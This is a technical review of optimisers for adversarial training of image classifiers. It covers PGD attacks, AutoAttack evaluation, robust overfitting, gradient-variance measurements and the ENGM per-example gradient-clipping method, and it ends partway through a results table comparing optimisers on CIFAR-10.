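# Optimisers built for adversarial training: what their convergence guarantees prove and how far their gains in robustness hold

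## Adversarial training and the part the optimiser plays in it

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks, most often image classifiers, resistant to inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. A classifier that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after a change to its pixels too small for a person to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. In adversarial training, a search procedure alters each training image, within a set limit, to push the network's error as high as it can, and the network then learns from the altered image. Training on the unaltered images is called natural training.

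Natural and adversarial training both need an optimiser, a rule that uses information about the error to update the network's weights. Adversarial training usually uses stochastic gradient descent with momentum (momentum SGD), which researchers developed for natural training. Some have since argued that adversarial training needs its own optimiser. Whether they are right depends on the problem the optimiser has to solve in adversarial training and on how one measures success.

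### The min-max objective

Write $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $L(\theta,x,y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

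The set $S$ contains the perturbations $\delta$ that the attacker may add to an image. With the weights held fixed, the inner maximisation searches $S$ for the perturbation that gives the highest loss on one image. The outer minimisation searches for the weights that minimise the average of these highest losses. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, in practice over the training set. If $S$ contains only the zero perturbation, the formula reduces to natural training.

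If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no permitted perturbation changes its label. This guarantee requires the true maximum loss, but training uses only the strongest perturbation that an attack found. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, therefore treats adversarial training as an approximation to the robust risk rather than an exact solution of the inner maximisation problem.

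### One training step

A step begins with a mini-batch, typically 128 images drawn at random. The attack on them is usually projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts each image at a random point within the limit and then repeats

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y)\big).$$

The gradient here is taken with respect to the pixels, so it gives the direction in which changing each pixel value would raise the loss. Taking only its sign moves every value up or down by the same amount $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ moves any value that has gone past the limit back to it. The weights stay fixed throughout. PGD-10 repeats the step ten times, and each repetition requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so adversarial training takes roughly ten times the computation of natural training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because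 it takes a single large step.

After the attack, the training program computes a different gradient at the perturbed images, this time with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as constants. This is not obviously valid, since changing the weights would also change the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues justified it with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at an exact maximiser gives a direction of descent for the worst-case loss, provided the functions are continuously differentiable. Common networks do not meet that condition, and PGD finds only approximate maximisers, so the case for treating the perturbations as constants is mainly empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' runs, the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily.

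The outer optimiser receives these weight gradients. Writing $g_i$ for the gradient on example $i$ and $B_t$ for the mini-batch at update $t$, momentum SGD is

$$v_{t+1}=\beta v_t+\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t} g_i,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,v_{t+1}.$$

The vector $v$ is a decaying sum of past mini-batch gradients. At the usual $\beta=0.9$, a gradient from ten updates ago still carries about a third of its original weight. The learning rate $\eta$ scales each update. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* (Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2022) uses a typical recipe of 120 epochs (passes through the training set), a learning rate of 0.1 cut tenfold at epochs 75 and 90, and weight decay of 0.0005, which draws the weights slightly towards zero at each update.

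AdamW, the main alternative to momentum SGD in ordinary deep learning, also averages past gradients, but it divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. A weight with consistently small gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large gradients, whereas under momentum SGD it would hardly move. AdamW also applies weight decay directly to the weights instead of adding it to the gradient. Switching optimisers does not change the attack procedure, but the weights being attacked will soon differ.

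### Limits, test images and networks

The size of the permitted perturbation depends on how one measures it. An $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to each pixel value, an $\ell_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of squared changes, and an $\ell_1$ limit caps the sum of the absolute changes. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses limits of 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$.

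Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, 10,000 of them kept for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and so has 3,072 colour values. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker may shift every value by up to 8/255. An $\ell_1$ attacker may either change each value by about 1/255 or push a dozen values across their whole range. Robustness under one limit need not carry over to another. A network that Yan and colleagues trained with SGD against $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone classified 45.8% of test images correctly under $\ell_\infty$ attack but only 8.1% under $\ell_1$ attack.

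CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training images in a thousand classes. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network of 18 layers, with shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it. Its close variant, PreActResNet-18, has 11 million weights. WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers, each about ten times as wide as in the basic design, and Yan and colleagues count about 48 million weights in it. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and process them as a sequence, as language models process words.

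### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, so it means little without the name and size of the attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with PGD-7 at size 8/255, had a natural accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

PGD-20 is still too kind to some networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the trouble to its fixed step size and to its use of the cross-entropy loss. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and PGD has nothing to follow, although an adversarial example may lie close by. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks without any tuning:

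- PGD with an automatic step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method on a loss that does not change when the network's scores are scaled up;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein used it to re-test 49 published networks. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one of them, and lower by more than ten points for 13. The public CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%, while a later defence by Wang and Zhang fell from 66.9% to 26.9%, which reversed their ranking. A gain of one or two points under PGD-20 is therefore weak evidence that an optimiser improves robustness.

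*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 networks on the public leaderboard RobustBench for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 8/255. Their mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.4%. The best reached 75.3%, with a natural accuracy of 93.6%.

### What a convergence rate measures

Theorists instead judge optimisers by how quickly the weights approach a stationary point, where the gradient of the average loss is zero. Such a point may be a good minimum, a poor one, or a saddle from which the loss still falls in some direction. A convergence rate is a bound on how fast the gradient shrinks as the number of updates grows. For plain SGD on a smooth loss, with a suitable learning rate, a standard theorem shows that the squared length of the gradient, averaged over $T$ updates, is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of updates halves the bound.

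The constant depends among other things on the gradient variance

$$\sigma^2=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_i-\bar g\rVert^2,$$

the mean squared distance between one example's gradient and the average gradient $\bar g$. (Theorems usually take $\sigma^2$ as the largest value this can have at any setting of the weights.) Suppose a network has a single weight and four training examples. If their gradients are 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2 and the variance 0.5. If they are −4, 0, 4 and 8, the average is again 2, but the variance is 20. An optimiser that used all four examples would make the same move in both cases. One that draws two at a time sees an average between 1.5 and 2.5 in the calm case and anything from −2 to 6 in the other, and at −2 it moves the weight the wrong way. Larger mini-batches and smaller learning rates both dampen this noise, at a price in computation or in speed.

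Such a convergence theorem covers the loss on the training set under the perturbations used in training, not the share of new images that the model classifies correctly under AutoAttack. This gap often does little harm in natural training, where test accuracy tends to keep improving as training goes on, but it matters more in adversarial training.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks adversarially for the usual number of epochs and tested them along the way. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. They found the same decline, called robust overfitting, on CIFAR-100 and, far more severely, on ImageNet, where robust accuracy against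 perturbations of $\ell_\infty$ size 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Measuring natural accuracy does not reveal the decline. In the SGD run of Yan and colleagues described above, natural accuracy rose from 78.6% at the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to 82.4% at the last, while robust accuracy fell by four points. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) traces the drop in robust accuracy to particular test images. The network classifies these correctly under PGD-20 at the best checkpoint but not at the last, though it still classifies their unperturbed versions correctly.

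The simplest remedy is to stop early. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images, picked the checkpoint that did best on them under attack, and came within 0.2 points of the best checkpoint of the whole run. Plain PGD training with early stopping also matched the published result of TRADES, a method that balances natural against robust error and that researchers had considered a substantial advance. Much of the apparent progress had come from the choice of checkpoint. That choice can distort any comparison of optimisers in the same way, so a careful comparison reports both the best checkpoint and the last.

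Training with a single-step attack can fail more abruptly, through catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks collapses within an epoch. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, drew straight lines from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along these lines the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% in relative terms. This failure differs from robust overfitting, but it shows more clearly that two settings of the weights with nearly equal training loss can differ enormously in robustness. An optimiser that reaches a low training loss sooner may therefore yield a less robust classifier than one with a poorer convergence rate.

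### Does the outer problem need its own optimiser?

There is a mathematical reason to suspect that it does. The standard theorems assume a smooth loss, meaning that a small move of the weights changes the gradient only a little. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, showed that the inner maximisation can destroy this property even when the underlying loss has it. Their bound on the change of gradient between two settings of the weights is

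$$\lVert\nabla \mathcal L_\epsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla \mathcal L_\epsilon(\theta_2)\rVert\le L_{\theta\theta}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert+2\epsilon L_{\theta x},$$

where $\mathcal L_\epsilon$ is the average worst-case loss at perturbation size $\epsilon$, and the two constants measure how sensitive the weight gradient is to the weights and to the input. The last term does not shrink as the two settings come together. It leaves room for the gradient to jump, which happens when a tiny move of the weights makes a quite different perturbation the worst one.

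Liu and colleagues give an example with one weight $\theta$, one input $x=1$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$. The worst input is $1+\epsilon$ for positive $\theta$ and $1-\epsilon$ for negative $\theta$. At $\epsilon=0.6$, the slope of the adversarial loss therefore jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as $\theta$ passes zero. At $\epsilon=1.2$ it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the best weight is zero and the classifier ignores its input. SGD provably converges to a stationary point on smooth natural losses, but for the adversarial loss Liu and colleagues could only bound how often large gradients occur. SGD can still make steady progress without a convergence guarantee, as the falling training losses of Mądry and colleagues show.

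Dabouei and colleagues argued that momentum SGD is not a proper choice for adversarial training because the gradients are larger and more variable. They proposed ENGM, which caps the size of each example's gradient before averaging. Others have kept the optimiser that updates the model's weights and changed the attack instead. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020), for example, trains a recurrent network to search for perturbations. Practice has changed little, and Yan and colleagues still described SGD as the default in 2026.

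The choice of optimiser matters, and what works in natural training is a poor guide to what works in adversarial training. *Generalist++* (2025) trains separate learners for natural and robust accuracy. Using Adam, the parent of AdamW, for the natural learner gave the highest natural accuracy with comparable robustness, but using it for the adversarial learners noticeably lowered their accuracy under AutoAttack. Those learners did better with momentum SGD, which the specialised optimisers are meant to replace. To show an advantage, the specialised optimisers have to beat well-tuned momentum SGD with early stopping on test images under a strong attack.

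## What adversarial training does to the gradients

The case for replacing momentum SGD began when Dabouei and colleagues compared the gradients of natural and adversarial training. They used each method to train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and VGG-8, a small convolutional network, on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Over 100 epochs they tracked the gradient variance and the mean norm (the average length of the gradients on single examples). The adversarial runs used PGD-10 with perturbations of size 8/255, and the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 75.

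The norm and variance of the gradients were both clearly higher in adversarial training than in natural training. After the learning rate was cut, both fell sharply in natural training, which Dabouei and colleagues read as a sign that the weights were settling into a minimum. In adversarial training, the norm grew and the variance rose steeply. They base their case against momentum SGD on this contrast, because its known convergence bounds get worse as the variance grows.

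### How large the effect is

In another experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Dabouei and colleagues varied the perturbation size and averaged both quantities over all training epochs. They also used the DeepFool attack to estimate the average distance from an image to the nearest point where the network changes its label. They did this for networks trained with momentum SGD and with ENGM, their optimiser that caps each example's gradient.

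| Perturbation size (× 1/255) | Mean norm | Variance | Distance, momentum SGD | Distance, ENGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (natural) | 4.25 | 118.1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 5.10 | 118.7 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 6.09 | 121.8 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 7.73 | 141.7 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| 8 | 10.04 | 185.2 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 14.21 | 253.5 | 1.24 | 1.49 |

At a perturbation bound of 8/255, the mean gradient norm is about 2.4 times its natural value and the variance about 1.6 times. At 10/255 the factors are 3.3 and 2.1. The standard deviation, which is in the same units as the norm, is only 25% higher at 8/255. If adversarial training had just multiplied every gradient by about 2.4, the variance would have risen 5.6-fold.

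Relative to their mean, gradient norms vary less in adversarial training than in natural training. In natural training the standard deviation (10.9) is more than twice the mean norm, which can only happen if a few gradients are very long and most are short. In adversarial training at 8/255 the standard deviation is 13.6 and the mean norm is 10.0, which means long gradients have become common. Some of the variation may be between epochs rather than between examples, because the averages pool the whole run.

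A rise of this size does not necessarily require a new optimiser. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, a theoretical analysis from 2025, derives bounds in which the noise in an adversarial mini-batch gradient falls in inverse proportion to the batch size, as it does in natural training. By that rule, increasing the mini-batch from 128 to about 200 images would offset the average increase in variance at 8/255. A lower learning rate would offset at least part of the increase in norm. The steep rise after the learning-rate cut, which the averages do not show, is harder to dismiss.

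The table is also weak evidence that high variance causes poor robustness, because larger training perturbations increase both variance and robustness. ENGM's advantage over momentum SGD grows with perturbation size, but not in proportion to the variance. At 6/255, ENGM's distance is 16% greater than momentum SGD's, although the variance is only 20% above its natural level. At 10/255, the variance has more than doubled, and the advantage is 20%.

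### The variance in the theorems

Dabouei and colleagues define $\sigma^2$ as a supremum over all settings of the weights, as the convergence theorems do, but they "roughly estimate" it during training. A training run covers a tiny part of the weight space, so the largest value found along it is only a lower bound on the supremum.

The supremum may be infinite. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) includes measurements of gradient noise in ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18, under the natural loss. Starting from the initial weights, the experimenters moved in ten random directions at each of 50 distances and estimated the variance of mini-batch gradients at each point. The variance was roughly a constant plus a term that grew as the distance to the power 1.25 on CIFAR-10, 1.19 on CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on ImageNet. If those curves continued indefinitely, the constant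 in the standard theorem would be infinite for natural training as well. The estimates of Dabouei and colleagues describe the region their optimiser passed through, which matters in practice, but they do not supply the theorem's constant.

The amount of useful signal in the noisy gradients depends on the length of the average gradient, which the mean norm also doesn't measure. The mean norm is the average length of the individual gradients. In the earlier one-weight example, the average gradient was the same in both cases, but the mean norm is 4 in the noisy case and 2 in the calm one.

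### Why the gradients stay large

With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient on an example is the product of the error in the predicted probabilities and the sensitivity of the network's outputs to its weights. When a network gives almost all the probability to the correct label, the error is close to zero and the gradient nearly vanishes. Natural training typically ends with nearly every training image fitted this closely, whereas adversarial training at 8/255 leaves many images with substantial errors. The difference between their gradients late in training therefore partly reflects how well each network fits its data, and would exist even if momentum SGD were working well.

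Liu and colleagues measured the norm of the mini-batch gradient at the start and end of training on CIFAR-10. Over the last 2,000 updates, the norm was almost zero in natural training and increased with perturbation size, in agreement with Dabouei and colleagues. Over the first 2,000 updates, however, larger perturbations gave smaller gradients, and the weights moved away from their starting point more slowly.

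The late increase is also uneven across training images. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images, ranked by how often the network had misclassified them during training. After the learning-rate cut, they measured the length of the error vector (predicted probabilities minus the correct answer) as a stand-in for gradient norm. The vector was short for easy images at every perturbation size, but for hard images it grew markedly longer as the perturbation size increased.

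They prove a similar result for a linear classifier with two classes. Suppose the classifier's score for the correct class is 1 on a hard example and 5 on an easy one, and an attack lowers both scores by 0.5. The error then rises from 0.27 to 0.38 on the hard example, but only from 0.007 to 0.011 on the easy one.

This suggests another explanation for ENGM's results. Lee and colleagues found that robust accuracy on the hard training images began to climb after the cut, when robust overfitting set in. They interpret this rise as memorisation. Removing the hard images late in training improved test accuracy, more so in adversarial than in natural training. An optimiser that caps long gradients limits the influence of these images, so it could improve robustness by reducing memorisation, whether or not it speeds up convergence.

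However, hard examples do not fully explain why the gradients grow after the cut. The training loss usually falls at that point and the model fits the hard images better, so the errors should be shrinking. If the gradients still grow, the outputs have probably become more sensitive to the weights, a change that the error vector does not measure.

Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, describes one way this can happen in natural training. Many networks, ResNet-18 among them, contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through. Multiplying the weights that feed such a layer by a constant leaves the output unchanged, but halving those weights doubles their gradient. Each SGD update lengthens these weights slightly, and weight decay shortens them. For plain SGD with learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the two effects balance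 when

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert\theta\rVert}=\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}},$$

where $g$ is the mini-batch gradient. A tenfold cut in the learning rate raises this ratio by a factor of about 3.2, though the new balance takes thousands of updates to establish. In Defazio's example, a language model with 120 million parameters, the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the gradients of the naturally trained networks fell after the same cut. But vanishing errors could hide the effect in natural training and not in adversarial training. Separating the two causes would require reporting the norm of the weights alongside the gradients.

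### Gradient scattering

Outer optimisation is difficult partly because gradients vary between examples at the same weights. The adversarial loss is also non-smooth, so its gradient can jump between neighbouring weights, which Liu and colleagues call gradient scattering. A larger mini-batch reduces the variance between examples, but an image's worst perturbation can still jump when the weights change slightly.

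To look for such jumps, they shifted the weights of trained CIFAR-10 networks slightly in two opposite directions and attacked the same images at both settings. When the directions were random, the two sets of perturbations were very similar. Along the direction in which the loss curved most sharply, the perturbations differed much more, and the robust error rose steeply. This maximum curvature also increased with perturbation size. The jumps therefore do occur, but they are concentrated in particular directions.

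The accompanying theorem is much looser. It assumes that the stochastic gradients are unbiased with bounded variance, and uses a particular constant learning rate. For a long enough run and any $c\ge 2$, it gives

$$P\big(\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_\epsilon(\theta_t)\rVert>c\,\epsilon L_{\theta x}\big)<\frac{4}{c^2-2c+4}.$$

At $c=2$ the bound is 1, which is uninformative. At $c=10$ it is just under 5%. This allows large gradients late in training but does not show that they must occur. The theorem also assumes that the underlying loss is smooth, which is not true for networks with the common ReLU activation. Liu and colleagues argue, however, that scattering still increases with perturbation size in these networks.

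They also tried to make the problem easier by starting with no perturbation and increasing it gradually to 8/255. For ResNet-18, a linear increase raised robust accuracy from 42.7% to 44.3% under a 100-step PGD attack with automatic step sizes. Because they intervened in training, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation. But a gradual increase also changes the images the network learns from, so we cannot attribute the gain to smoother gradients alone.

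### A case with exact dynamics

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, calculates the course of adversarial training exactly for simple models called single-index models. Their prediction depends on the input only through one weighted sum, as in linear and logistic regression. The inputs come from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions, and SGD uses each example once, so there is no fixed training set to memorise. As the number of input dimensions $d$ grows, the random path of the adversarial loss concentrates around a predictable curve that solves a system of differential equations.

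Linear regression with a single Gaussian class shows the mechanism. If the model misses its target by $r$, the worst $\ell_2$ perturbation of size $\epsilon$ increases the miss by $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert$, and the loss becomes $\tfrac12(|r|+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert)^2$. The gradient of this loss jumps at $r=0$, where the worst perturbation changes direction. Averaging over the inputs gives

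$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}=R+\epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\lVert\theta\rVert\sqrt{2R}+\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $R$ is the ordinary loss, half the mean squared miss. This average is smooth except where the weights or all the misses are zero. Jumps on single examples can thus average out over enough data, which the worst-case bound of Liu and colleagues does not take into account.

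Sabelli shows that SGD on this loss behaves almost like SGD on ordinary least squares with a changing learning rate and a changing penalty on the squared weights. Both depend on $q=\lVert\theta\rVert/\sqrt{2R}$, the length of the weights relative to the typical miss:

$$\eta_{\mathrm{eff}}=\eta\Big(1+\epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,q\Big),\qquad \lambda_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\epsilon^2+\epsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,/q}{1+\epsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,q}.$$

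When $\epsilon=0.5$ and $q=1$, the effective learning rate is 1.4 times the nominal one and the penalty is 0.46. If the fit improves until $q=10$, the effective learning rate rises to 5 times the nominal one and the penalty falls to 0.06. The effective learning rate therefore grows as the model fits its data, even if the nominal rate is constant.

The variance of the noise in each update is proportional to $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$. In ordinary regression without label noise, this variance falls to zero as the weights fit the targets, but in adversarial regression the term $\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ remains unless the weights go to zero. The model therefore reproduces the persistent gradients of adversarially trained networks. It does not obviously reproduce the rise in those gradients after the learning-rate cut, because a cut that lowered $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ would also lower the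 noise.

Sabelli calculates the largest learning rate at which SGD still moves closer to the weights that minimise the adversarial loss. In ordinary regression without label noise, this threshold is constant at $2d/\mathrm{Tr}(K)$, where $K$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and each update is scaled by $1/d$. In adversarial regression, the threshold shrinks to zero at the minimiser, so the learning rate has to decay for SGD to keep getting closer, although a constant rate need not make training diverge.

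The contrast with ordinary regression holds only when the labels have no noise. If $\epsilon=0$ in Sabelli's formula but the targets are noisy, the threshold again falls to zero at the minimiser. In this respect an adversary causes the same problem as noisy labels. The standard remedy is a decaying learning rate, which the usual recipe for momentum SGD already includes.

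## Clipping the gradient of each example

Clipping shortens a gradient only if it is longer than a set threshold, whereas a decaying learning rate shortens every update by the same factor, whichever images produced it. An optimiser can clip the averaged mini-batch gradient, which adds almost no computation. Alternatively, it can clip each example's gradient before averaging, as the ENGM of Dabouei and colleagues does, to limit how much any single image can affect the update.

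### From momentum SGD to ENGM

Momentum SGD adds the plain average of the mini-batch's gradients, $\hat g_t=\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t} g_i$, to its decaying sum $v$. One very long gradient can dominate this average, in direction as well as in length. Batch clipping, a common safeguard in training recurrent networks, limits only the length:

$$v_{t+1}=\beta v_t+\min\Big(\frac{c}{\lVert\hat g_t\rVert},1\Big)\,\hat g_t.$$

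If the average is no longer than $c$, nothing changes. Otherwise the rule shrinks it to length $c$ without turning it.

SNGM (stochastic normalised gradient descent with momentum) always divides the average by its own length:

$$v_{t+1}=\beta v_t+\frac{\hat g_t}{\lVert\hat g_t\rVert}.$$

Zhao, Xie and Li (2020), in *Stochastic Normalized Gradient Descent with Momentum for Large Batch Training*, designed SNGM for natural training with very large mini-batches. Their convergence bound for momentum SGD holds only if the learning rate is below a limit set by the smoothness of the loss. SNGM adds a term of length 1 to the momentum $v$ at each step, so $v$ never grows longer than $1/(1-\beta)$, which is 10 at the usual $\beta=0.9$, and their bound for SNGM holds for any positive learning rate. With mini-batches of 4,096 images, SNGM trained a 56-layer ResNet to 93.1% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10,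 while momentum SGD reached 88.6%. But SNGM also lengthens short gradients, so its steps do not shrink near a minimum unless the learning rate does.

ENGM moves the limit inside the average:

$$v_{t+1}=\beta v_t+\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t} w_i\,g_i,\qquad w_i=\min\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\lVert g_i\rVert},1\Big).$$

ENGM leaves an example's gradient unchanged if its length is at most $\alpha$, and otherwise shortens it to length $\alpha$ without changing its direction. In a mini-batch of 128, no image can therefore contribute more than $\alpha/128$ to the length of the average. If $\alpha$ is very large, ENGM is the same as momentum SGD.

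Take a network with two weights and a mini-batch of four images. Three gradients, of lengths 2, 3 and 4, point along the first weight, and the fourth, of length 40, points along the second. With $c=\alpha=5$, the optimisers add these vectors to $v$:

| Rule | First weight | Second weight | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum SGD | 2.25 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| Batch clipping | 1.10 | 4.88 | 5.00 |
| SNGM | 0.22 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
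| ENGM | 2.25 | 1.25 | 2.57 |

With momentum SGD, the vector lies 77 degrees away from the direction that three of the four images share. Batch clipping and SNGM shorten the vector but don't change its angle. ENGM gives the long gradient a weight of 5/40, or one eighth, which reduces the angle to 29 degrees.

Suppose instead that the long gradient points directly against the other three. The average gradient along the first weight is then −7.75. Batch clipping makes it −5, but ENGM makes it +1. A small step with ENGM would lower the loss on three images but raise the average loss over all four. This is an extreme case of clipping bias, the difference between the average of the clipped gradients and the true average gradient.

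### The cost of separate gradients

ENGM needs the length of every $g_i$, which an ordinary backward pass does not supply. For each layer, the pass multiplies a matrix of the layer's inputs by a matrix of the gradients at its outputs, which sums the contributions of all the images. *ZEMA* (2026), which proposes another optimiser that uses the spread between examples, notes that summing over the batch destroys that information. Storing 128 separate gradients for the 11 million weights of ResNet-18 would take about 5.7 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

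Dabouei and colleagues ran a separate backward pass for each image when using ENGM, which meant 128 passes per update. On a Titan RTX graphics card, an update took 5.06 seconds with ENGM, 0.60 with momentum SGD, 0.61 with batch clipping and 0.63 with SNGM. At those rates, 120 epochs of 390 updates would take 66 hours with ENGM and about 8 hours with momentum SGD.

Much of this overhead comes from the implementation. In a fully connected layer, one image's weight gradient is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. The weight gradient's length is the product of their lengths, so the program can compute it without forming the gradient. Ghost clipping extends the idea to other layers. It was developed for differential privacy, where per-example clipping limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's data. *Normalization Layer Per-Example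 Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, a 2024 paper on transformers, computes the lengths during the normal backward pass, with a similar amount of arithmetic but more memory traffic.

Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, used ghost clipping to train AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on unperturbed CIFAR-100 images. Training took 162 minutes, against 122 with batch clipping, so the overhead was a third rather than eightfold. On GPT-2, a small language model, they found that the extra time outweighed the benefit, so they clipped groups of eight text sequences instead. This added almost no overhead, and the validation loss fell by less than 0.01.

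ResNet-18 is a harder case than AlexNet because it contains batch normalisation, which rescales each image's activations using statistics of the whole mini-batch. The loss on one image therefore depends on the other images, and a layer's weight gradient no longer separates cleanly into one part per image. A fast and exact version of ENGM would probably need a different kind of normalisation, which could itself change robust accuracy.

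### Two approximations

Dabouei and colleagues reduced the computation by estimating the length of each image's weight gradient from the length of its input gradient, $\nabla_x L_i$, which is taken with respect to the pixels. One backward pass gives the input gradients of all 128 images separately, because each pixel belongs to only one image. On 1,000 training images, they found a strong linear correlation between the two lengths, which grew stronger during training. Some correlation is expected because both gradients contain the error in the predicted probabilities as a factor.

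A-ENGM (approximated ENGM) fits a straight line to this relation:

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta L_i\rVert\approx\gamma_1\lVert\nabla_x L_i\rVert+\gamma_0.$$

Every $\tau$ updates, it computes the exact weight gradients for one mini-batch, regresses their lengths on those of the input gradients, and blends the new slope and intercept into a running average. Between these measurements it uses the line to estimate each image's weight:

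$$\hat w_i=\min\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\gamma_1\lVert\nabla_x L_i\rVert+\gamma_0},1\Big).$$

N-ENGM (naive ENGM) sets $\gamma_0$ to zero and absorbs $\gamma_1$ into the threshold, so it doesn't need to fit a line. It compares the length of the input gradient with a smaller $\alpha$.

Both methods then multiply each image's loss by $\hat w_i$ and run ordinary momentum SGD on

$$\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}\hat w_i L_i.$$

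If the program treats $\hat w_i$ as a constant, the gradient of $\hat w_i L_i$ is $\hat w_i g_i$, so exact estimates would reproduce ENGM. Opacus, PyTorch's library for private training, uses the same reweighting to avoid storing per-example gradients.

Dabouei and colleagues print "max" where this formula for $\hat w_i$ has "min", both in the equation and in the pseudocode. With "max", the gradients of lengths 2, 3, 4 and 40 would become 5, 5, 5 and 40, so the rule would lengthen the short gradients and leave the long one unchanged, which is the opposite of what ENGM does. The exact rule has "min", and they describe $\hat w_i$ as an approximation to it, so "max" is almost certainly a misprint. Anyone implementing the method from the pseudocode would need to change "max" to "min".

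Dabouei and colleagues found that estimation errors in $\hat w_i$ averaged less than 10% throughout training. But they measured these errors at thresholds of 0.1, 1 and 3, and used a threshold of 5 in their main experiments.

An update took 0.75 seconds with N-ENGM and 0.83 with A-ENGM at $\tau=50$. ENGM's 128 extra passes add 4.46 seconds to a momentum SGD update, or about 0.035 seconds each. Spread over 50 updates, the passes add about 0.09 seconds per update, which accounts for the gap between N-ENGM and A-ENGM.

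### Seven optimisers on CIFAR-10

Dabouei and colleagues compared the optimisers on ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 against PGD-10 with perturbations of size 8/255. They chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy under PGD-20 on 1,000 held-out images. They averaged three runs but did not report the spread. The thresholds were 25 for batch clipping, 5 for ENGM and A-ENGM, and 0.5 for N-ENGM. A seventh rule gives every example's gradient the same length. All figures are percentages, and overfitting is the fall from the best to the last checkpoint as a share of the best.

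| Outer optimiser | AutoAttack | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | Overfitting (as printed) | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum SGD | 46.77 | 50.87 | 44.15 | 13.2 | 84.70 |
| Batch clipping | 47.59 | 51.88 | 46.62 | 10.1 | 83.98 |
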